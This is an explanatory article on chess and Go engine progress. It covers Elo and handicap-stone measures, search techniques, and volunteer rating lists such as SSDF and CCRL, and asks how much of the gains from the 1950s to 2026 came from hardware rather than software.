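# Chess and Go engine progress in Elo and stones per year, and how much of it came from hardware

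## How engine strength and computing effort are measured

Chess and Go programs are among the oldest projects in artificial intelligence. Alan Turing and Claude Shannon wrote about chess-playing machines around 1950, and the first Go programs followed in the 1960s. For most of the time since, programmers and hobbyists have measured the programs' strength by playing them against one another and against people. Each game therefore provides a decades-long record of progress on an unchanging task, which is rare in the field. In both games, programs improved from beginner's level to well above the best human players.

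Over the same decades, computers became many thousands of times faster and programmers found better methods. People have long disputed how much of the engines' improvement came from each. AI forecasters have joined the dispute because the answer bears on whether progress would continue if computers stopped getting faster. Answering the question requires a unit for playing strength and a unit for computing effort.

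### Elo ratings

The Elo system takes its name from Arpad Elo, the physicist and chess master who designed it for the United States Chess Federation. It gives every player a number. The difference between two players' numbers predicts the score in a series of games between them, where a win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. If D is a player's rating minus the opponent's, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

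Two players with equal Elo ratings are each expected to score 50%. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* gives an expected score of just under 76% for a player rated 200 points higher than the opponent. A 400-point lead raises the expected score to about 91%, or ten game points for every one the opponent scores.

Testers usually know the score, s, and want the rating gap, D, so they rearrange the formula as D = 400 × log10(s / (1 − s)). If a new version of a program scores 65% against the old one, s / (1 − s) is 0.65 / 0.35, or 1.857. The logarithm of that is 0.269, so the gap is about 108 points. The original formula converts a gap back into a score. For a gap of 14 points, 10^(−14/400) is 0.923, so the stronger program's expected score is 1 / 1.923, or 52%. An advantage that small is hard to detect because, if no games are drawn, a tester needs about 2,500 games before a 52% score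 is two standard errors above 50%.

The official tables of the world chess federation, FIDE (2023), differ slightly from the formula. They give 110 points for a 65% score because Elo used the normal curve, while the formula uses the logistic curve, which is easier to work with. FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system* describes the formula as a close approximation to the tables, and the two-point difference is smaller than the margins of error published in engine rating lists.

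The Elo scale has no natural zero. Adding 500 points to every player's rating would not change any prediction, so a rating is meaningful only within the pool of players who produced it. In human chess, according to Regan, 2200 is informally considered master level, a grandmaster needs 2500, and Magnus Carlsen reached 2882 in 2014. Engines now have ratings far above 3000, but these ratings come almost entirely from games between engines.

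### Ranks and stones in Go

Go players have an older measure, the kyu and dan ranks. Learners hold kyu ranks, which count down from about 30 kyu to 1 kyu as they improve, and strong amateurs hold dan ranks, which count up from 1 dan to about 7 dan. Professionals have a separate dan scale with much narrower steps. When players of different rank meet, the weaker one takes Black and puts extra stones on the board before White's first move. One amateur rank is worth about one handicap stone, so a 5 kyu takes three stones from a 2 kyu, and a 2 kyu takes three from a 2 dan. When the gap is a single rank, Black moves first and White gives up the points that normally compensate for moving second.

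A difference in Elo predicts how often the stronger player will win an even game, while a difference in stones is the head start the weaker player needs to have an equal chance. Beginners throw away an early lead many times in a single game, but experts seldom do, so a one-stone gap between experts produces a more lopsided score in even games than a one-stone gap between beginners. Stones therefore can't be converted to Elo points at a fixed rate, and a program that improved by exactly one stone every year would not gain Elo points at a constant rate.

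### How a program chooses a move

A chess program, or engine, chooses a move by looking ahead through possible continuations (search) and assigning a number to the positions it reaches (evaluation). In the traditional design, programmers wrote the evaluation by hand. Regan gives the usual piece values in hundredths of a pawn: 300 to 350 for a knight or bishop, around 500 for a rook, and 850 to 1,000 for a queen, with corrections for factors such as king safety and piece mobility. The program works back from the last positions in its search to the current move, assuming that each side picks the move with the best evaluation for itself.

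Searching further ahead is difficult because the number of continuations grows so quickly. A typical chess position allows 30 to 40 legal moves, and one move by one player is called a ply. At 35 moves per turn, looking four plies ahead means considering about 1.5 million positions, and looking eight plies ahead means considering more than two trillion.

Alpha-beta search reduces the number of positions a program must examine without changing the answer. Suppose the program has found that its first candidate move is worth 3, and that the opponent has a reply that holds the second to 2. The second move cannot beat 3 whatever the other replies are worth, so the program skips them. In the best case, which requires trying good moves first, the work falls to about the square root of the full count, and searching eight plies takes about as much work as four did before. Regan writes that in practice,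 with such cutoffs alone, each further ply multiplies the work by about 6. At that rate, a computer twice as fast searches only about 0.4 of a ply deeper in the same time. Later programs also use late move reductions, which Regan counts among the techniques credited with much of the software side of the gain. These programs search only the most promising moves to full depth and the rest less deeply, so they sometimes miss something.

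This approach worked poorly in Go because the board has 361 points, there are often more than 200 legal moves, and nobody managed to write rules that judged a half-finished position well. The breakthrough came in the mid-2000s with Monte Carlo tree search. Starting from the current position, the program follows the moves that have done best so far, with some allowance for moves it has hardly tried, until it reaches a position that is not yet in its tree. It then plays out the rest of the game with quick, partly random moves and uses the result to update the record of every move along the path. Each such simulated continuation is called a playout. After thousands of playouts, the tree is deep where the results were good and shallow elsewhere, and the program plays the move it has tried most often.

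Neural evaluation replaces the hand-written rules, or the random finish of a playout, with a neural network. The network estimates who is winning in a given position, and in some designs it also lists the moves most worth searching. Developers train it beforehand on very large numbers of positions, often from games that the program has played against itself. Neural evaluation works with either kind of search. Among chess engines, Stockfish combines a small, fast network with alpha-beta search on ordinary processors, while Lc0 combines a large network with a form of Monte Carlo tree search and normally runs on a graphics card.

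### Counting the computing

The usual measure of computing effort in chess is the node, one position visited in the search. Speed in nodes per second, multiplied by thinking time, gives nodes per move. According to the Stockfish 18 release notes, the engine can search over 500 million positions a second on the highest-end hardware, which would come to over 90 billion nodes at three minutes a move. An engine with twice the time visits about as many nodes as it would on a machine twice as fast, so testers often imitate better hardware by giving the engine more time. In Go, the equivalent unit of effort is the playout.

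Node counts are safe for comparing a program with itself. They are less reliable for comparing different programs, because evaluating a position takes far more computation with a large network than with a few hand-written rules, and Lc0 visits far fewer nodes per second than Stockfish does. Extra processors raise the node count, but, as Regan notes, chess programs get less than the full benefit from them. Speed in nodes per second also depends on both the program and the machine. Stockfish has a command that measures it, which the Stockfish 17.1 release notes present as a test of the user's machine, but a programmer who finds a faster way to generate moves will raise the same figure on the same computer.

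All of this is search compute, the work done during a game. Engines that use neural networks also need training compute, the work done beforehand to produce the network. An engine can play on a laptop with a network that took a large cluster of machines to train, and its nodes per move don't measure that training.

### Two kinds of rating list

Most of the long-term record of chess engine strength comes from volunteers. The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) has rated programs since 1984. According to an SSDF FAQ from about 1995, its members ran the tests at home on their own computers, at the serious tournament pace of 40 moves in two hours. Each rating applies to a program running on a particular machine. For example, the list at that time rated Genius 3.0 on a 90 MHz Pentium at 2440 points, with a 95% range from 2391 to 2494. To set the overall level of the ratings, members entered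 computers in Swedish tournaments and played several hundred games against people. They asked readers to attach no significance to differences of 10 or 20 points.

The SSDF list moved to faster hardware as members bought better computers. In the mid-1990s it was passing from 486 processors to the first Pentiums, and by the time of *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2020-12* (2020) the newest test machine was an eight-core AMD Ryzen. The top of the list therefore shows what the best available program could do on a good home computer of its day. This fairly describes progress as a chess player would experience it, but it combines the effects of better software and faster hardware. For example, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* traces an unusual jump in 2008 to a new program, Rybka 3, which entered the list along with a new generation of test machines.

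The CCRL lists, kept by another group of volunteers, instead hold the hardware constant. Their testers also own different computers, but they adjust the time limits to compensate. Under CCRL's first published rules, a tester timed a standard calculation by the engine Crafty. The calculation took 48 seconds on the reference machine, an AMD Athlon, where engines had 40 minutes for 40 moves. Engines had 40 × 55 / 48, or about 46 minutes, on a machine that took 55 seconds, and about 23 minutes on one that took 28 seconds. An engine running on a single processor thus searched a comparable number of nodes on any machine. Once computers were so much faster that, by CCRL's estimate, the old 40 minutes equalled about 15 minutes on a current machine, the group adopted a newer reference processor and a 15-minute control. That processor, an Intel i7-4770k from 2013, was still the standard in September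 2026, according to Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*.

On a fixed-hardware list of this kind, a difference between an old and a new program should reflect software alone, and the rules help considerably. Testers switch off learning between games and replace each engine's own library of opening moves with a generic one, whereas SSDF lets programs use the libraries their makers supply. Hardware can still affect the ratings, however. CCRL treats the ability to use several processors as part of an engine's strength and lets the rating reflect it. Engines with large networks need a graphics card, whose speed can't be judged from a calculation on an ordinary processor, and Banks's tables print the card's name beside the engine's, as in "Lc0 0.32.1 RTX 5050".

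Ratings from different lists also can't be subtracted from one another. In Banks's update, Stockfish 18 is rated 4093 on the list for Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces behind the pawns, and 3829 on the list for a related variant. Each rating is valid within its own pool. Kominek (2026), in *Real engine ELO*, says that CCRL's fast and slow lists for ordinary chess likewise each rank their own engines accurately, and that faster games show the differences between engines more clearly.

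### Dividing a gain between program and machine

Suppose, then, that somebody has an old program and a new one, an old machine and a new one, and can rate every combination in a single pool. There are four ratings:

| | Old machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| Old program | A | B |
| New program | C | D |

The whole gain is D − A. If the machine is changed first, hardware is credited with the old program's gain, B − A, and software with the remainder, D − B. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses a similar method, subtracting the approximate contribution of hardware from overall progress. Changing the program first is equally valid, and credits C − A to software and D − C to hardware. The two methods agree only if the new machine adds the same number of points to both programs, and there is reason to doubt that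 it does, because programmers write for the computers they have. Regan describes how 64-bit processors decisively favoured a way of storing the board that people had been discussing since the late 1950s. A program built around that method loses part of its advantage on an older chip.

In practice, some of the four ratings are usually missing. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) gives ratings for version 23.4 of the engine Arasan on both the newer and the older machine, but for the earlier version 23.01 only on the newer one, so A is blank. Over longer spans, a program from the 1980s would lose practically every game against a current one, and SSDF regards matches across more than 400 points as meaningless. Raters therefore have to estimate the difference between A and D by adding up many smaller steps, each with its own error, and often the program and the machine both change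 in the same step. The dispute over hardware is about how much of that difference came from the machine and how much from the program.

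## The chess record, 1957 to 2026

No computer of Turing's day could run his chess program, so he worked out its moves by hand, taking 15 to 30 minutes for each. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) therefore begins its record of chess programs in 1957, when Alex Bernstein's program was playing complete games on an IBM 704 mainframe. The program played like a novice. Ten years later, MacHack became the first program to enter a tournament, where it drew one game and lost four.

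Early programmers tried to imitate people by having their programs consider only a few plausible moves. During the 1970s the strongest programs switched to brute force, which means examining every legal move to a fixed depth. In 1968 David Levy, an international master rated 2380, had bet that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. He later said that no program was good enough to make a formal challenge worth playing until 1977. He won the bet in 1978, though Chess 4.7 scored one and a half points against him.

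The next gains came with special hardware. According to Regan, the best machines from Belle in the early 1980s to Deep Blue in the 1990s used purpose-built circuits to handle the board. Belle and Cray Blitz earned the first computer ratings above 2200, the informal master level. HiTech passed 2400 in 1988. Deep Thought, which Feng-hsiung Hsu and others developed at Carnegie Mellon University, then became the first program to beat a grandmaster, Bent Larsen, in a regular tournament game. Its rating of 2552 was at grandmaster level.

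### How the search saves work

Fast circuits would have achieved little without methods for skipping positions. If each side always has 35 legal moves, a full search six plies deep ends in 35^6 positions, about 1.84 billion. Alpha-beta search, the oldest method for reducing this work, can skip many of them.

To be sure of the value of its best move, the program must show that it can get at least that much and that it can't get more. To show the first, it needs to examine only one good move at each of its own turns but every reply at each of the opponent's, which makes 1 × 35 × 1 × 35 × 1 × 35 = 42,875 final positions. To show the second, it needs to examine all of its own moves but only one good answer to each, which makes another 42,875. The two sets share one line of play, so the total is 85,749, less than a twenty-thousandth of the full count. With b moves per turn and an even depth d,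 the work falls from b^d to about 2 × b^(d/2).

Programs get close to this best case by searching in rounds, first one ply deep, then two, then three, and using each round's results to order the moves for the next. The earlier rounds add little computation. If each extra ply multiplies the work by 6, together they take only a fifth as much work as the last round.

Transposition tables save work when different move orders lead to the same position. Three moves by each side, if none interferes with the others, can come in 3! × 3! = 36 orders. A program without a table would analyse the resulting position 36 times. With a table, it stores the result the first time and looks it up afterwards, provided the stored search went deep enough. To find the entry quickly, the program gives each combination of piece and square its own random 64-bit number and combines the numbers for all the pieces on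 the board into a single key. There are 12 kinds of piece and 64 squares, so this takes 768 numbers, plus 13 for the side to move, castling rights and en passant captures. A move changes only a few components of the key, so the program can update it without rescanning the board.

Null-move pruning relies on the fact that in chess, making a move is nearly always better than passing. The program lets one side pass and runs a shallower search. If that side is still so far ahead that the opponent would have avoided the position, a real move would almost certainly do at least as well, so the program stops searching the position. At a factor of 6 per ply, a search three plies shallower takes 1/216 as much computation. The reasoning fails in zugzwang, where every legal move makes things worse and passing would be best. Such positions occur mostly in endgames, and programs can usually recognise them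 in advance.

Late-move reductions also exploit move ordering, by searching less promising moves to a shallower depth. Engines usually search a late move again if it turns out better than expected. However, a brilliant move can look bad at shallow depth, so the engine may miss it. Regan gives the extreme case in which the reduced depth is half the full depth, so the engine might not find a hidden mate in n plies until its search reaches 2n. According to Regan, reductions of only three or four plies are still enough to make the work grow by less than a factor of 2 per ply.

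A program that searches a billion positions can look almost 6 plies ahead if its work grows by a factor of 35 with each ply, between 11 and 12 plies if the factor is 6, and about 30 plies if the factor is 2. The 30-ply search is less reliable for its depth than the 12-ply search, because null-move pruning and late-move reductions can both lead to mistakes that plain alpha-beta search would not make. In practice, the benefit of the extra depth has far outweighed the harm from these mistakes. Null-move pruning spread among chess programs in the 1990s, and late-move reductions in the mid-2000s.

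### Home computers and Deep Blue

When SSDF's list opened in 1984, its leader was much weaker than the big machines, and a good club player would have beaten it comfortably. According to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, it was the Novag Super Constellation, a dedicated chess computer with a 4 MHz 6502 processor, rated 1631.

Developers of the strongest programs disagreed about what more speed would bring. Hans Berliner, who built HiTech, and his colleagues concluded from matches between versions of their own programs that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world-championship player in the foreseeable future. Hsu's group expected a basic search of 14 or 15 plies, with critical lines followed beyond 30, to reach a rating of 3400. Regan judged that Deep Thought's successor fell between the two predictions.

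That machine was IBM's Deep Blue, which could calculate 200 million positions a second. It lost to Garry Kasparov, the world champion, in 1996. IBM upgraded it heavily, and in May 1997 it won the return match 3½–2½, the first time a computer had beaten a reigning champion in a match at standard tournament time limits. (Thompson and colleagues date the victory to 1996, but Kasparov won that year's match.) In three minutes, Deep Blue could calculate 36 billion positions, enough to search between 13 and 14 plies if each ply multiplies the number of positions by 6. A 1998 chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec puts Deep Blue at 13.

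Ordinary computers caught up with Deep Blue within a decade of IBM retiring it. In 2005, Shredder 9, running on a 1.2 GHz Athlon, passed the best human ratings on SSDF's list. Deep Fritz beat Vladimir Kramnik, then world champion, 4–2 in 2006. In 2009, Pocket Fritz scored 9½ out of 10 in a tournament on a handheld device.

Very few games connect the computers of this period with the human rating scale. Regan counts only a few hundred serious ones over forty years, and at most a dozen for any major version of a machine. He therefore rates the moves themselves. He has Rybka 3, the leading engine of 2008, analyse each position and converts the size and frequency of a player's errors into an Elo figure, using a model he trained on thousands of human games. Some of his results:

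| Year | Program | Opponent or event | Rating of its moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Chess 4.7 | David Levy | 2120 ± 490 |
| 1983 | Belle | US Open | 2180 ± 300 |
| 1988 | HiTech | Open tournaments | 2495 ± 270 |
| 1988 | Deep Thought | Long Beach | 2780 ± 230 |
| 1997 | Deep Blue | Garry Kasparov | 2850 ± 190 |
| 2002 | Deep Fritz | Vladimir Kramnik | 3055 ± 140 |
| 2006 | Deep Fritz | Vladimir Kramnik | 2985 ± 160 |
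| 2009 | Pocket Fritz | Mercosur Cup | 2905 ± 165 |
| 2015 | Jonny | World computer championship | 2970 ± 110 |

The margins are two standard errors, and their width is justified, since HiTech's moves came out at 3085 in a four-game match in 1989 and at 2445 in the world computer championship the same year. Even so, the estimates clearly rise from the late 1970s to the late 1990s, broadly in line with the ratings people gave the machines at the time. The flat stretch after 2002 is harder to interpret. Regan takes it as a sign that Elo gains shrink over time, but warns that the method loses resolution above 3000, where the players are about as good as the judge.

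### The jump of 2008

On SSDF's list, the best rating rose fairly steadily until 2007, then jumped in 2008. AI Impacts, a research group that looks for sudden breaks in technological trends, fitted a straight line to the top year-end ratings from 1984 to 2018 and found that the 2008 jump equaled four years of progress at the usual rate. No jump in the series reached ten years, the group's threshold for a substantial discontinuity.

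At around 50 points a year, four years of progress comes to about 200 points. SSDF had moved its testing from a 1.2 GHz Athlon with 256 MB of memory to a 2.4 GHz Intel Q6600 with 2 GB, and at the same time Deep Rybka 3 had overtaken Rybka 2.3.1 at the top of the list. The average program on the list gained 120 points from the hardware change.

Grace separated the two causes by looking at CCRL and at CEGT, another volunteer list. Both had a large jump at about the same time without changing hardware, so Rybka 3 really was a big improvement. SSDF's jump was larger than theirs by roughly 120 points, the amount its average program had gained. If hardware accounts for that much of the four-year jump, Rybka 3 accounts for less than two years' worth. The discussion under *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* describes the jump as an artefact of SSDF's list that similar lists lack. Grace's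 archived copies of those lists are evidence against this, although the extra 120 points or so do seem to be peculiar to SSDF.

The 120 points combine the effects of three changes. The new machine had twice the clock speed, four times as many processor cores, and a 64-bit operating system instead of a 32-bit one. From CCRL's figures for different versions of Rybka, Grace estimates that each doubling of cores adds 30 to 60 points and the 64-bit system about 30. Two doublings of cores would then account for 60 to 120 points, leaving no more than 30 for the doubled clock speed. Chess programmers' rules of thumb were 60 points for doubling the speed and 40 for doubling the processors. With two doublings of processors and the 64-bit gain, those add up to 170 points, 50 too many. One likely reason is that some programs on the list could use only one of the four cores.

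SSDF later moved to the eight-core Ryzen, running at 3.6 GHz. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2022-12* (2022) gives ratings for three engines on both this computer and the Q6600. Stockfish 9 was 37 points higher on the Ryzen, Chiron 5.01 was 19 higher and Pedone 3.1 was 77 higher. These gains are smaller than the 120 points of 2008, but each rating has a margin of error of 25 to 43 points, so the comparison is rough.

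### Ratings that fall

After 2008, SSDF's top rating did not rise overall for several years, falling about as often as it rose. Old programs don't get worse, so the drops came from changes in the estimated ratings, not from a fall in the best available strength. Testers recompute the whole list whenever they add games, and an engine's rating depends on its opponents' results as well as its own.

*The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2022-05* (2022) introduced that year's leader, Lc0 0.28.2, at 3591 after 280 games, 15 points ahead of Stockfish 13. By December the same version was at 3575 and only one point ahead. Changes in rating method have moved ratings much more. At the start of 2012, all the leading engines on CEGT's list dropped by around 200 points together, which Grace attributes to a change in how CEGT calculated ratings. Graham Banks of CCRL similarly told her that some late jumps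 on his list came from the group's experiments with its rating method.

Comparing two engines within a single edition of a list is therefore safer than subtracting an old edition's top rating from a new one's. Such a comparison shows that the standstill after 2008 was temporary. In the December 2022 edition, Stockfish 9 on the Q6600 is rated 244 points above Deep Rybka 4 on the same model of computer.

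### Stockfish and neural evaluation

Stockfish, a free, open-source program developed by volunteers, has been the leading engine for most of the period since the mid-2010s. According to an estimate in the Stockfish 11 release notes, that version could match the human champion while running on a four-core processor with a thousandth of the champion's thinking time. It still used a hand-written evaluation function.

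Stockfish 12 added a neural network in 2020, using a design called NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network"). It is efficient because its input is essentially a list of the pieces and their squares. A move usually changes only two to four entries, so the engine updates the totals in the network's first layer instead of recalculating them. This lets an ordinary processor evaluate millions of positions a second. For some years the engine kept its old hand-written evaluation alongside the network. Stockfish 16.1 removed the last of it in 2024, according to its release notes.

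The size of the improvement depends a good deal on who measured it. Stockfish's developers reported that release 14, from 2021, was at least 400 points stronger than Stockfish 7, from 2016, a gain of about 80 points a year. SSDF, which tests engines in long games, measured far smaller gains. In its December 2022 list, Stockfish 10 has 3510 points and the next five releases have 3535, 3554, 3574, 3557 and 3574, all on the Ryzen machine. Stockfish 11's gain of 25 points over Stockfish 10 was half the 50 its developers had claimed. The first release with a neural network gained 19 points on this list, well within the margins of error. Another engine, Booot, gained 42 when its author replaced the ordinary evaluation with a neural one.

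Part of the difference comes from self-play inflation, since matches between versions of one program tend to show larger rating gaps than matches against other programs. Slower games also narrow the gaps, because the weaker engine has time to find a good enough move and more games end in draws.

Pohl (2026), an independent tester, provides a second set of measurements for recent releases. He plays each version against Stockfish 19 in 3,000 games on identical notebooks. Each engine runs on a single thread and has 30 minutes plus five seconds a move. The table compares the developers' stated gains with the differences in his list of 27 November 2026.

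| Release | Compared with | Developers' stated gain | Gain in Pohl's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 16.1 (February 2024) | 16 | up to 27 | 19 |
| Stockfish 17 (September 2024) | 16 | up to 46 | 35 |
| Stockfish 17.1 (2025) | 17 | up to 20 | 11 |
| Stockfish 18 (January 2026) | 17 | up to 46 | 29 |
| Stockfish 19 (September 2026) | 18 | up to 44 | 30 |

Pohl's figures are always lower than the developers', by about a quarter to a half. Both sets of matches are between versions of Stockfish, so self-play inflation can't explain the gap. The probable explanation is that the developers report gains of "up to" a given figure, which points to the most favourable of several tests, while Pohl's games are long. Most of his ratings have a margin of error of about 9 points, so a single row of the table is weak evidence, but the consistent direction across rows is informative.

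The top rating in computer chess depends on the list. In December 2022, SSDF ranked Lc0 first at 3575, one point ahead of Stockfish 13 and Stockfish 15, with error margins of at least 25 points on all three. Stockfish 17.1 led the CCRL (2026) blitz list of 16 May 2026 with 3792 points on eight processors. In Fischer random chess, Banks rated a newer engine, Reckless 0.9.0, at 4101 on 5 September 2026, eight points ahead of Stockfish 18 and within the margin of error. His group was just starting to test Stockfish 19. Stockfish has kept its lead over Reckless in tournament play. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the superfinal* reports its victory in the Top Chess Engine Championship.

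### Points per year

Three published rates cover most of the record:

| Source of the rate | Period | Elo a year | Ratings used |
|---|---|---|---|
| L. Stephen Coles | 1960 to 1994 | about 40 | The best programs of each time |
| Grace | 1985 to 2007 | about 50 | SSDF's year-end leaders |
| Thompson and colleagues | 1957 to 2019 | 37.6 | Programs from games against people, then computer championships |

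Coles worked his figure out for a magazine article in 1994, and Grace's survey reports it beside her own.

The difference between 38 and 50 Elo points a year would amount to over 700 points in sixty years. Some of it comes from the choice of programs. Grace followed only the leader at the end of each year, while Thompson and colleagues fitted a regression line to every program they had found, including those that were not the best of their time. Thompson and colleagues also took their ratings from two pools. They used games between computers and people up to 2006, and results from the World Computer Chess Championship after that, when people could no longer compete with the programs.

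The starting point of SSDF's list probably matters more. In 1984 the best home computer was rated 1631, while Belle and Cray Blitz were already above 2200, so for much of the period Grace measured, small machines were catching up to a level that large ones had reached before. A rise of 50 points a year from 1985 to 2007 adds up to 1,100 points. A series that started at Belle's level and ended at the same rating as SSDF's would have gained only about half as much. The scales are not identical, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that 50 points a year describes progress on home computers better than progress among the best machines of any kind. The home-computer trend lasted a long time, with the top rating rising from 1631 in 1984 to 3575 in December 2022, or 51 points a year, if one ignores the adjustments SSDF made to its scale in between.

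All these rates include the effect of faster computers, but the recent figures for Stockfish do not, because each comparison runs both versions on the same machine. A fair test for a slowdown therefore compares the recent figures with Stockfish's gain of 80 points a year between 2016 and 2021, when it adopted neural evaluation. From Stockfish 16, at the end of June 2023, to Stockfish 19, in September 2026, the developers' stated gains add up to at most 136 points, or 43 a year. Pohl's list gives 94 points over the same period, or 30 a year. By either measure, the yearly gain has fallen by about half or more.

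The decline has not been steady. In NextChessMove's logs of changes to the program's code, *Dev Builds » 20260131-1146* (2026) dates Stockfish 18 to 31 January, and *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026) dates Stockfish 19 to 5 September. In Pohl's test, the engine gained 29 points in the sixteen months before Stockfish 18, or 21 a year, and 30 points in the seven months between Stockfish 18 and 19, or about 50 a year. In December 2025, Rucsandescu and Uski's *Stockfish 20251130 rocks!* (2025) discussed Pohl's fear that progress would soon stall again. By November 2026, Pohl's list had the newest development version 15 points above Stockfish 19, with a margin of error of 9. These two short intervals are not enough to establish that the pace has recovered.

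Elo may also be a poor measure of progress at this level. Nearly everyone who studies the question believes that chess is a draw with perfect play, and Regan describes how this could put a ceiling on ratings. If today's best engine drew half its games against a perfect opponent and lost the rest, it would score 25%. That corresponds to a gap of 191 points, the most by which any player could ever lead it. If it drew four games out of five, the ceiling would be only 70 points away. Engines would keep finding better moves but gain fewer and fewer points for them.

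Testers try to keep differences between engines visible by starting games from lopsided openings, which the engines play twice, swapping colours. The openings Pohl uses favour White so heavily that Black won only 41 of his 39,000 games, yet 63% were draws. Another approach is to measure time instead of points. According to the Stockfish 17 notes, someone who upgrades from Stockfish 14 can analyse games at least six times faster at roughly the same quality on the same computer, a gain from three years of releases.

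## The Go record in stones and rating points, 1970 to 2026

Albert Zobrist wrote the first Go program in 1968 and described it in his 1970 dissertation. He also invented the random-number keys that chess programs use for their transposition tables, originally for Go. His program played badly, as did nearly every other Go program for the next 35 years.

People counted progress in stones because the programs were so weak. An Elo rating requires games that either side might win, and a Go program of the 1980s or 1990s would have lost every even game against a serious player, which would have shown only that the gap was large. A large enough handicap gives both sides a chance of winning. If a 6 dan amateur and a program are about even when the program starts with 13 stones, the program is 13 ranks weaker, or about 8 kyu. The programs also seldom entered human tournaments, so handicap games are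 the only measurements for most of the early record.

### Why hand-written evaluation failed

Counting pieces gives a chess program a usable evaluation, because a player who is a rook ahead usually wins. In Go, every stone is identical and most stay on the board. A stone's value depends on whether its group will survive, which may depend on a sequence of twenty future moves. A program that misjudges one large group can be wrong about the score by dozens of points.

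Zobrist's program used an influence function. Each black stone raised the value of nearby points, each white stone lowered it, and the program treated points with high totals as Black's likely territory. This works fairly well when all the stones are safe, but the function gives a dead group as much influence as a living one.

Chess programs could compensate for a crude evaluation by searching deeper, since a bad capture usually shows up within a few plies. Go programs couldn't do this because the number of positions grows much faster and a doubtful group may remain unsettled for a hundred moves. After one move by each side, there are 400 possible positions in chess and 361 × 360 = 129,960 in Go. Go programmers instead wrote pattern libraries and small searches for local fights, and had the program consider only a handful of plausible moves, much as the first chess programmers had done.

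### The Ing challenges

The longest early series of measurements came from prize matches sponsored by the Ing Foundation, a Taiwanese body that promotes Go. The winner of its annual tournament for programs, which ran from 1985 to 2000, could challenge three young players, taking a handicap. Nick Wedd, who lists games between people and programs at computer-go.info, describes most of these players as trainee professionals in their early teens, about 6 dan on the European scale. A program that won two of the three games collected the prize for that handicap, and the next prize required a smaller one. The prize for beating a top player without a handicap was 40 million Taiwanese dollars.

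| Year | Program | Handicap | Program's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Goliath | 17 stones | 0 of 1 |
| 1991 | Goliath | 17 stones | 3 of 3 |
| 1991 | Goliath | 15 stones | 0 of 3 |
| 1993 | HandTalk | 15 stones | 1 of 3 |
| 1994 | Go Intellect | 15 stones | 0 of 3 |
| 1995 | HandTalk | 15 stones | 2 of 3 |
| 1995 | HandTalk | 13 stones | 2 of 3 |
| 1996 | HandTalk | 11 stones | 0 of 3 |
| 1997 | HandTalk | 11 stones | 2 of 3 |
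| 1998 | The Many Faces of Go | 9 stones | 0 of 3 |
| 1999 | Go4++ | 9 stones | 0 of 3 |
| 2000 | Wulu | 9 stones | 0 of 3 |

The record fell from 17 stones to 11 in six years, or one stone a year. Including the three failures that followed, it fell six stones in nine years. Grace describes the pace as a bit under a stone a year.

The record in the table didn't change for four years and then dropped by four stones in a single event, but steady improvement could have produced much the same pattern. Some of the unevenness comes from the rules. The handicap for each successive prize fell by two stones, so a one-stone improvement might not show. Three games are also a poor test, because a program with a 30% chance of winning each game still wins at least two about one time in five. HandTalk had won a game at 15 stones in 1993, so it was probably not far from the prize two years before winning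 it.

The opponents changed as well, from young 5 dans in 1991 to youth champions aged nine and ten in 1995. According to David Fotland's report of the 1995 event on computer-go.info, a reporter stepped on the main power cord around move 100 and shut down all the computers. The players restarted all three games, and HandTalk lost only to the nine-year-old.

A larger problem is that the young players had hardly met the programs before, and people who had studied a program could give it far more stones. In 1998 Jean-loup Gailly, a 5 kyu, beat HandTalk while giving it at least 17 stones, which would make it about 22 kyu instead of 8. Wedd points out that Gailly was playing the commercial version, which may have been weaker, but thinks it mattered more that Gailly had played many games looking for its faults. In *Two Representative Computer Go Games*, Martin Müller, a 6 dan who wrote Go programs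 himself, describes a game that August in which he gave Many Faces 29 stones and won by six points. A few months later Many Faces won the Ing tournament.

The British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs* confirms that very strong players of the time could beat programs while giving them 25 to 30 stones. The association's *Computer / Human Go Challenge* estimates Go4++ at 8 kyu around 2000 and gives the same warning that people improve quickly against a program once they know its mistakes. The Ing results are therefore best read as the strength of programs against players unfamiliar with them.

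### Monte Carlo tree search

In 2006 Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published a rule for deciding which move a program should explore next, and Go programmers adopted it almost at once. Each possible move gets a score:

w/n + c × √(ln N / n)

Here n is the number of playouts that began with the move, w is how many of them the program won, N is the number of playouts from the position so far, and c is a constant the programmer chooses. The second term is the allowance for moves the program has hardly tried.

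Suppose that after 1,000 playouts, one move has won 55% of its 900 playouts and another has won 45% of its 100. With c = 1, the first scores 0.55 + 0.09 = 0.64 and the second scores 0.45 + 0.26 = 0.71, so the program tries the second move. If that move keeps winning 45% of the time, its score falls to the first move's score after about a hundred more playouts, and the program returns to the better move.

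The method needed no hand-written evaluation of unfinished positions because it played games to the end, when the score is easy to count. A nearly dead group dies in most playouts, so the average result reflects this without any rule about dead groups. More computing also improved the results in a way it had not before, because extra playouts make the averages more accurate and the tree deeper.

The effect appeared first on the small 9×9 board. In March 2008 the French program MoGo played three even 9×9 games against Catalin Taranu, a 5 dan professional, and won one. Wedd notes that MoGo's 256-core computer was working only in the game it won. On the full board, Taranu gave MoGo nine stones and still won.

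By then all the leading programs used Monte Carlo methods, and Wedd considers his warning about learned weaknesses less relevant from 2008 on. The playouts are partly random, so a person can't count on a program repeating a blunder.

### Server ratings and matches against professionals

Programs also began to play on the KGS Go Server, which ranks people and programs by their results in online games. A KGS rank is much better evidence of strength than three tournament games because it comes from many games against many opponents, including people who come back to exploit a weakness.

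Grace collected the KGS ranks of Zen19, a version of the leading Japanese program Zen, from 2009 to 2013, and found that it gained close to one dan a year. She checked this against Sensei's Library, a Go wiki that recorded when various programs had reached a rank and held it for at least 20 rated games in a row. Those records also gave a gain of around a stone a year, but they probably come from KGS too, so they aren't an independent check.

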